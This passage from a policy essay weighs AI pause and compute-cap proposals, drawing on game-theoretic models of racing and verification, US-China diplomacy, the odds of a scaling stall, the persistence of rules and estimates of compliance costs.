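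Sacks answered Amodei differently, writing that if a company's unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. Whether or not that suspicion is fair, his advice faces the same problem among companies that the table shows among countries.

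Gan (2026) models that problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three companies each decide how much of their compute to devote to making AI more capable. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company would destroy the stakes of all three. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies take 18 months to get there when they race, and would take 69 under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

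If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its competitors slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. But if every company published its findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. The value of being ahead is therefore a large part of what drives the race in this model. The model can't show that real companies race for this reason, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose the racing speed he had assumed. It also doesn't include a stall in AI scaling.

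Later in September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit speed, and in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race, since each company would still gain as much from going faster.

A rule that binds all American companies would not bind their foreign rival. In Gan's paper on agreements between countries, if the companies move at the pace that is best for them jointly, a foreign follower overtakes them after about 13.6 months. So Trump and Johnson have a real objection to a strict domestic limit, provided that progress continues and the rival doesn't slow down.

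Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, proposed to deal with that objection by negotiating an agreement under which the United States and China would both stop training and releasing new models until they could ensure that leading AI systems can't escape human control. She accepts that America should try to win the race, as long as it can do so safely. Amodei has a stricter condition for any deal. In a passage NPR quotes, he wants either "ironclad verifiability" or terms modest enough that cheating "would not be militarily existential". In the table, good verification shortens the time a cheat can benefit, and modest terms reduce the amount a cheat can gain.

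Beijing didn't accept the American framing. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI, and called for open development. Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed saw the slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei had asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China in the same essay. One of the experts, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running", which is the incentive shown in the table.

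The two governments have since agreed to talk. Berkowitz reported the plan on 26 September (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and Beijing soon called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models and alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

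When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails but gives few details. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These steps are modest, because an alert channel lets one government warn the other about an accident but doesn't let either check what the other is training.

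### How long an agreement could last

Gan's paper on agreements calculates how much checking would be enough. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances undetected while the other pauses gets 3.2, and the one that pauses gets 0.6. The payoffs rank in the same order as in the table above, and these numbers are also invented.

Inspectors discover cheating at random, at an average rate of m times a month. A discovery helps only if it comes within a window of w months, before the cheat has caught up. The cheat therefore escapes with probability e^(−mw) and otherwise ends up in a race, so cheating doesn't pay if

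3.2·e^(−mw) + 1.0·(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Inspections cost each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause, so m can be at most 0.056. Together, these conditions mean that the window has to be at least 6.9 months long.

Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The time a follower needs to catch the leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the burden of inspections that deter cheating exceeds the value of the pause to either country.

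| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |

These dates depend on the chosen payoffs, so they are not a forecast for a real treaty, but they show that a long pause would need cheap inspections or a limit on new chips. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause in which inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

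Deterring a calculating government from cheating also takes less inspection than reassuring a nervous one. When inspectors are just active enough to make cheating not worthwhile, it would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting this to 10 percent would require inspectors to be six times as active. At the start of the pause, each country would lose 5.2 from that much inspection, more than three times what it gains from pausing. Gan also leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn.

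Being overtaken may matter less than the model implies. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and passes the leader during the freeze, the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it resumes, because its research is much faster. Cheating benefits the follower in Gan's example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

If AI scaling had stalled, countries would be less tempted to cheat, since a secret training run would gain them little. If the payoff from successful cheating were 2.6 instead of 3.2, the window would need to be only 1.2 months long, and countries could keep the agreement for much longer. So someone who rejects even a mutual limit because China would cheat has to explain what China would gain by cheating during a stall.

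But a stall might also make the pause less valuable, because models that don't improve add little new danger. If pausing together were only 0.2 better than racing, and successful cheating another 0.1 better, the window would have to be about 55 months. Neither country would then pay for the inspectors, though they would also have little reason to want the pause.

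## Uncertainty about the stall, and rules that outlast it

Someone can think that AI scaling has probably stalled without being sure of it. If they also worry that a legal cap on compute would still be in force when progress resumed, they can consistently say both that more compute probably brings little and that a cap would, on average, forfeit a lot of value.

Suppose this person puts the chance of a lasting stall at 80 percent and the chance of renewed progress at 20 percent. A cap costs 0.1 percent of GDP a year during a stall and 2 percent if progress resumes. The expected cost is

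0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.08% + 0.40% = 0.48%

In a $30 trillion economy, that is $144 billion a year. Five sixths of it comes from the case the speaker considers unlikely, in which scaling has not stalled. The speaker would have to be about 95 percent sure of the stall for the expected cost to fall to 0.2 percent.

This reconciles the cost claim with only a weaker version of the stall claim. Someone who says bigger models bring nothing must replace the 20 percent with zero, which leaves a cost of 0.1 percent. Given how much frontier models improved in 2026, 20 percent also looks low for anything broader than pretraining. A higher figure raises the expected cost but makes the stall claim harder to defend.

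The 2 percent figure holds only if the cap stays in place throughout the period of renewed progress. If legislators repealed it a quarter of the way through, the expected loss would be 0.18 percent. So the argument depends on how long rules last as well as on the odds of a stall.

### The same chance applies to the dangers

A 20 percent chance of renewed progress is also a 20 percent chance of whatever dangers more capable models bring. Suppose that the cap would prevent expected harm worth 3 percent of GDP a year if progress resumed, and none during a stall. The result then depends on where the speaker counts the 20 percent:

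| Where the 20 percent counts | Expected loss | Expected harm prevented | Net value of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and dangers | 0.48% | 0.60% | +0.12% |
| Neither | 0.10% | 0 | −0.10% |
| Benefits only | 0.48% | 0 | −0.48% |
| Dangers only | 0.10% | 0.60% | +0.50% |

The positions in the first two rows are each consistent, although they differ on the cap. An opponent in the third row is selective, using the 20 percent to estimate lost benefits but ignoring it when dismissing dangers.

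A supporter in the last row makes the opposite mistake. *We're Not Ready*, a forum post whose author would choose a worldwide pause now, starts from a chance of more than 10 percent that transformative AI arrives within a few years. That is a sensible way to reason about a serious danger, but the author has to apply the same probability when estimating what a pause would forfeit.

An opponent can pass this test and still reject the cap by arguing that renewed progress would bring large benefits and small dangers. In the example, the cap isn't worth its cost if the harm it would prevent once progress resumes is below 2.4 percent of GDP (0.48/0.2), or $720 billion a year. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, that harm is equivalent to a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 4,700 for every American.

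Uncertainty about whether AI scaling has stalled can't show that the danger is smaller than this. Opponents of a cap need a separate argument, either that the abilities that make models useful don't also make them dangerous, or that a measure that forfeits less value than a cap would contain the danger.

Qureshi (2024) takes the second route in *Compounding Intelligence*. He expects progress to continue, and argues that a more resilient society, better evaluations and monitoring are enough to handle the risks. This works only if evaluators find dangerous abilities before many people can use them. He also expects that a graduate student will eventually be able to train human-level AI on an ordinary university cluster, so monitoring a few large companies wouldn't be enough.

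He thinks attempts to curb AI would fail for a similar reason, because chips and open models would keep improving. But if a cap can't hold AI back, the world wouldn't forfeit much of its gain from AI. The main loss would be that the country adopting the cap falls behind others.

### Why rules may persist

When a law creates an agency, the agency's staff have a reason to keep the law in force. Companies that have paid to comply may want to keep it too, if it holds back newcomers. A law's requirements can also grow. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 makes US agencies assess the environmental effects of major projects. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a 2014 government report that found the average assessment took 1,675 days, more than four and a half years.

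Early rules can also set precedents for later ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. California's legislators used the same number in SB 1047 and, after the governor vetoed that bill, in SB 53, which became law in September 2025.

Enforcement powers can be broader than the rule seems to need. Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter. LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that the bureau's questions "may not be limited to" the topics listed in the proposal, so the bureau could have asked for more without a new law.

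Rules do end, however. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls Biden's order "now-repealed". A president can repeal an order with a signature, but repealing a statute takes a vote of Congress, and ending a treaty involves other countries. The fear of a permanent rule is therefore most reasonable for a treaty with its own inspectors.

The economist Robin Hanson makes the broadest case against such rules on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks "pause" is a misleading name because it suggests that researchers will soon find reliable ways to control AI and that governments will then relax the rules. He sees little reason to expect that. If the rules last as long as regulators stay worried, they could last a very long time.

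Hanson also expects the rules to spread. He estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. Many more countries and companies could then afford AI of any given power, and regulators would have to watch them all. No clear line separates AI from other software, so he sees a risk that an agency would end up regulating most computing. He thinks enforcement would in effect require a world government.

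He adds that regulation works best on concrete harms and stable technologies, and that people learn to control things mostly by working with them. Someone who thinks scaling has stalled can use much of this argument, because AI can get cheaper even if the best models don't get better.

In the best reply, a reader agreed that brilliant new insights are unlikely but attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to "foolish mistakes" that companies make in haste. Slowing down could let companies prevent some of those mistakes with existing methods, so a pause could be useful even without a breakthrough. This doesn't address Hanson's worry about how the rules would end. But he concedes that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, so his case also depends on how likely a disaster is, and another reader asked him to state his probability of human doom.

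Hanson's historical claim that attempts of this kind have "typically just blocked change indefinitely" is also open to question. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked which changes he meant.

### Expiry dates, thresholds and triggers

An expiry date changes what happens if legislators do nothing. In the example, a permanent cap forfeits 4.8 percent of a year's GDP over ten years. If legislators never renew it, a cap that expires after two years forfeits 0.96 percent. If they renew it half the time it comes up, the expected loss is 1.9 percent, and if they renew it nine times out of ten, 3.9 percent. An expiry date therefore protects opponents only if legislators are willing to let the law lapse.

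Bostrom describes how a temporary halt might never end. People often give far more weight to immediate risks than to distant ones, so each time the halt is due to end, they may decide to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would usually end these delays, but it might not if one international body controlled the timing.

The other weakness of an expiry date is that it doesn't depend on what models can do. A cap might lapse just as progress resumed, when its supporters would need it most. But legislators would by then have two more years of evidence about the stall.

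Revising a compute threshold can keep a law from covering smaller and smaller companies. SB 1047 would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. O'Keefe and Frazier explain that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, while the cost threshold would have risen with inflation. When regulators first discussed 10^26 operations in 2023, that much computation cost about $100 million. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, $100 million would buy 5.4 × 10^26 operations five years later, so the amount of computation needed for a model to be covered would have risen even if no one revised the law.

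If better methods triple efficiency every year, a developer could match the original 10^26-operation model after five years with about 4 × 10^23 operations, and the law wouldn't cover the result. That is harmless if only the most capable models of the day are dangerous, but if a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, is dangerous in anyone's hands, the threshold should fall over time. So an opponent can't assume that regulators would only raise it.

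Having the cap take effect only when a model reaches a certain capability score would lower the expected loss from 0.48 to just 0.40 percent. The cap wouldn't apply during a stall, but it would start once progress resumed. An opponent of the cap who expects a stall therefore needs a second trigger that lifts it, for instance when new models pass safety tests. If tests lifted the cap for half of the period of renewed progress, the expected loss would fall to 0.20 percent.

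Both triggers need good measurements. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was too wide to show whether the model had crossed a 24-hour threshold. Safety tests may be no better. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 percent risk would pass three tests in a row about half the time if no safety work were done between them.

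### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom still finds that a policy of responding to test results does better than a fixed delay. One reason is that the best delay depends on how fast AI is becoming safer, which legislators can't know in advance. In his simplest timing model, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year before superintelligence and m₁ of 0.07 percent after a successful launch, while the risk that a launch kills everyone falls at a rate r. People alive today gain from waiting until that risk has fallen to

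(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Faster safety progress makes it worth holding out for a lower risk. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, the formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years |

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

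On this view, a cap during a stall comes at the wrong time. It would add little safety, and Bostrom warns that people may be less willing to pause later if they conclude that an early pause was pointless. But a late pause needs someone with the power to call it at short notice.

He prefers that a leading company pause and use up its own lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, though these leads now last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, especially if it grew out of a political movement against AI. An international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, since development could not continue anywhere else. A pause might also backfire through secret programmes, a recession, or a sudden jump in capability caused by chips that accumulated in the meantime. Supporters can reply that several of these problems apply to a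 badly designed pause and are reasons to design a better one.

The main objection to the paper is moral. Bostrom counts only people alive today, whereas his 2003 calculation depended on future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". A critic in a forum discussion expects people to quote the paper in support of acceleration and forget its assumptions. Bostrom himself says that choosing the best timeline would require considering important factors he left out. An opponent of limits who cites the paper should therefore mention whose interests it counts and that it often recommends a pause.

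### Costs that don't depend on capability

Some costs of a law arise whether or not models improve. Companies have to write reports, governments have to pay inspectors, and developers may abandon projects when they can't tell what a court would hold them liable for. Someone certain of a stall can consistently object to these costs, because the law would be protecting people from models that never arrive. But the costs have to be very large to support the claim that limits on AI would forfeit enormous value.

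O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on complying with all regulation. If that share held across the American economy, the total would be roughly $240 billion a year. AI rules that raised that total by a tenth would cost about 0.08 percent of GDP.

City Journal cites a cost estimate of $4 billion to $177 billion for existing AI regulation, but its source doesn't support that range. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) examined two additions to California's privacy law. One requires companies to assess the risks of processing personal data, and the other lets consumers opt out of automated decisions. The $4 billion is the low estimate of the first rule's cost over ten years, based on official figures. The $177 billion is the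 high estimate of the second rule's cost over the same period, based on working hours estimated by the chatbot Grok, which Rinehart had asked to play a compliance officer.

They also seem much too high for the inputs Rinehart gives. The official cost of the risk assessments is $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million a year after that. Over ten years that is less than $0.8 billion, but Rinehart's range is $4 billion to $7 billion. For the second rule, Grok's highest estimate was 730 hours per company in the first year. At the official wage of $91.14 an hour, the 52,326 companies together would spend $3.5 billion, about 0.01 percent of annual GDP. If they repeated that work every year for ten years, they would spend $35 billion, a fifth of the $177 billion.

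City Journal's other figure, 1,140 hours of work for a single rule, is the chatbot Claude's estimate for quarterly reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, which would have applied to at most 15 companies. The official estimate was 333 hours each, and the other two chatbots estimated 280 and 380. The head of a payments company gave a much higher cost, up to $815,500 a year per company, but even that is only $12 million a year for all 15. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic". He fairly points out that small firms may have to hire consultants at several times the official wage.

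AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* used four language models to estimate the cost of another bill, AB 1018. The estimates were $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade, and billions to low trillions of dollars in total. The article acknowledges that the total includes more companies than the state would probably regulate. Even at $6 million per firm, a $1 trillion total would require at least 167,000 firms.

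O'Keefe and Frazier suggest keeping such costs down by delaying a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work. In their example, a law against exporting dangerous models would take effect a month after the government found a tool that could identify those models with error rates of at most 1 percent, for at most $10,000 per test. They concede that the dangerous models might arrive before the tool does. If AI stalled before anyone could build the tool, the law would never take effect, which would suit an opponent who expects a stall.

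This helps only with tasks that software can do. O'Keefe and Frazier note that no AI system could remove the burden of a mandatory six-month wait. Nor could AI make up for the training runs that a compute cap forbids.
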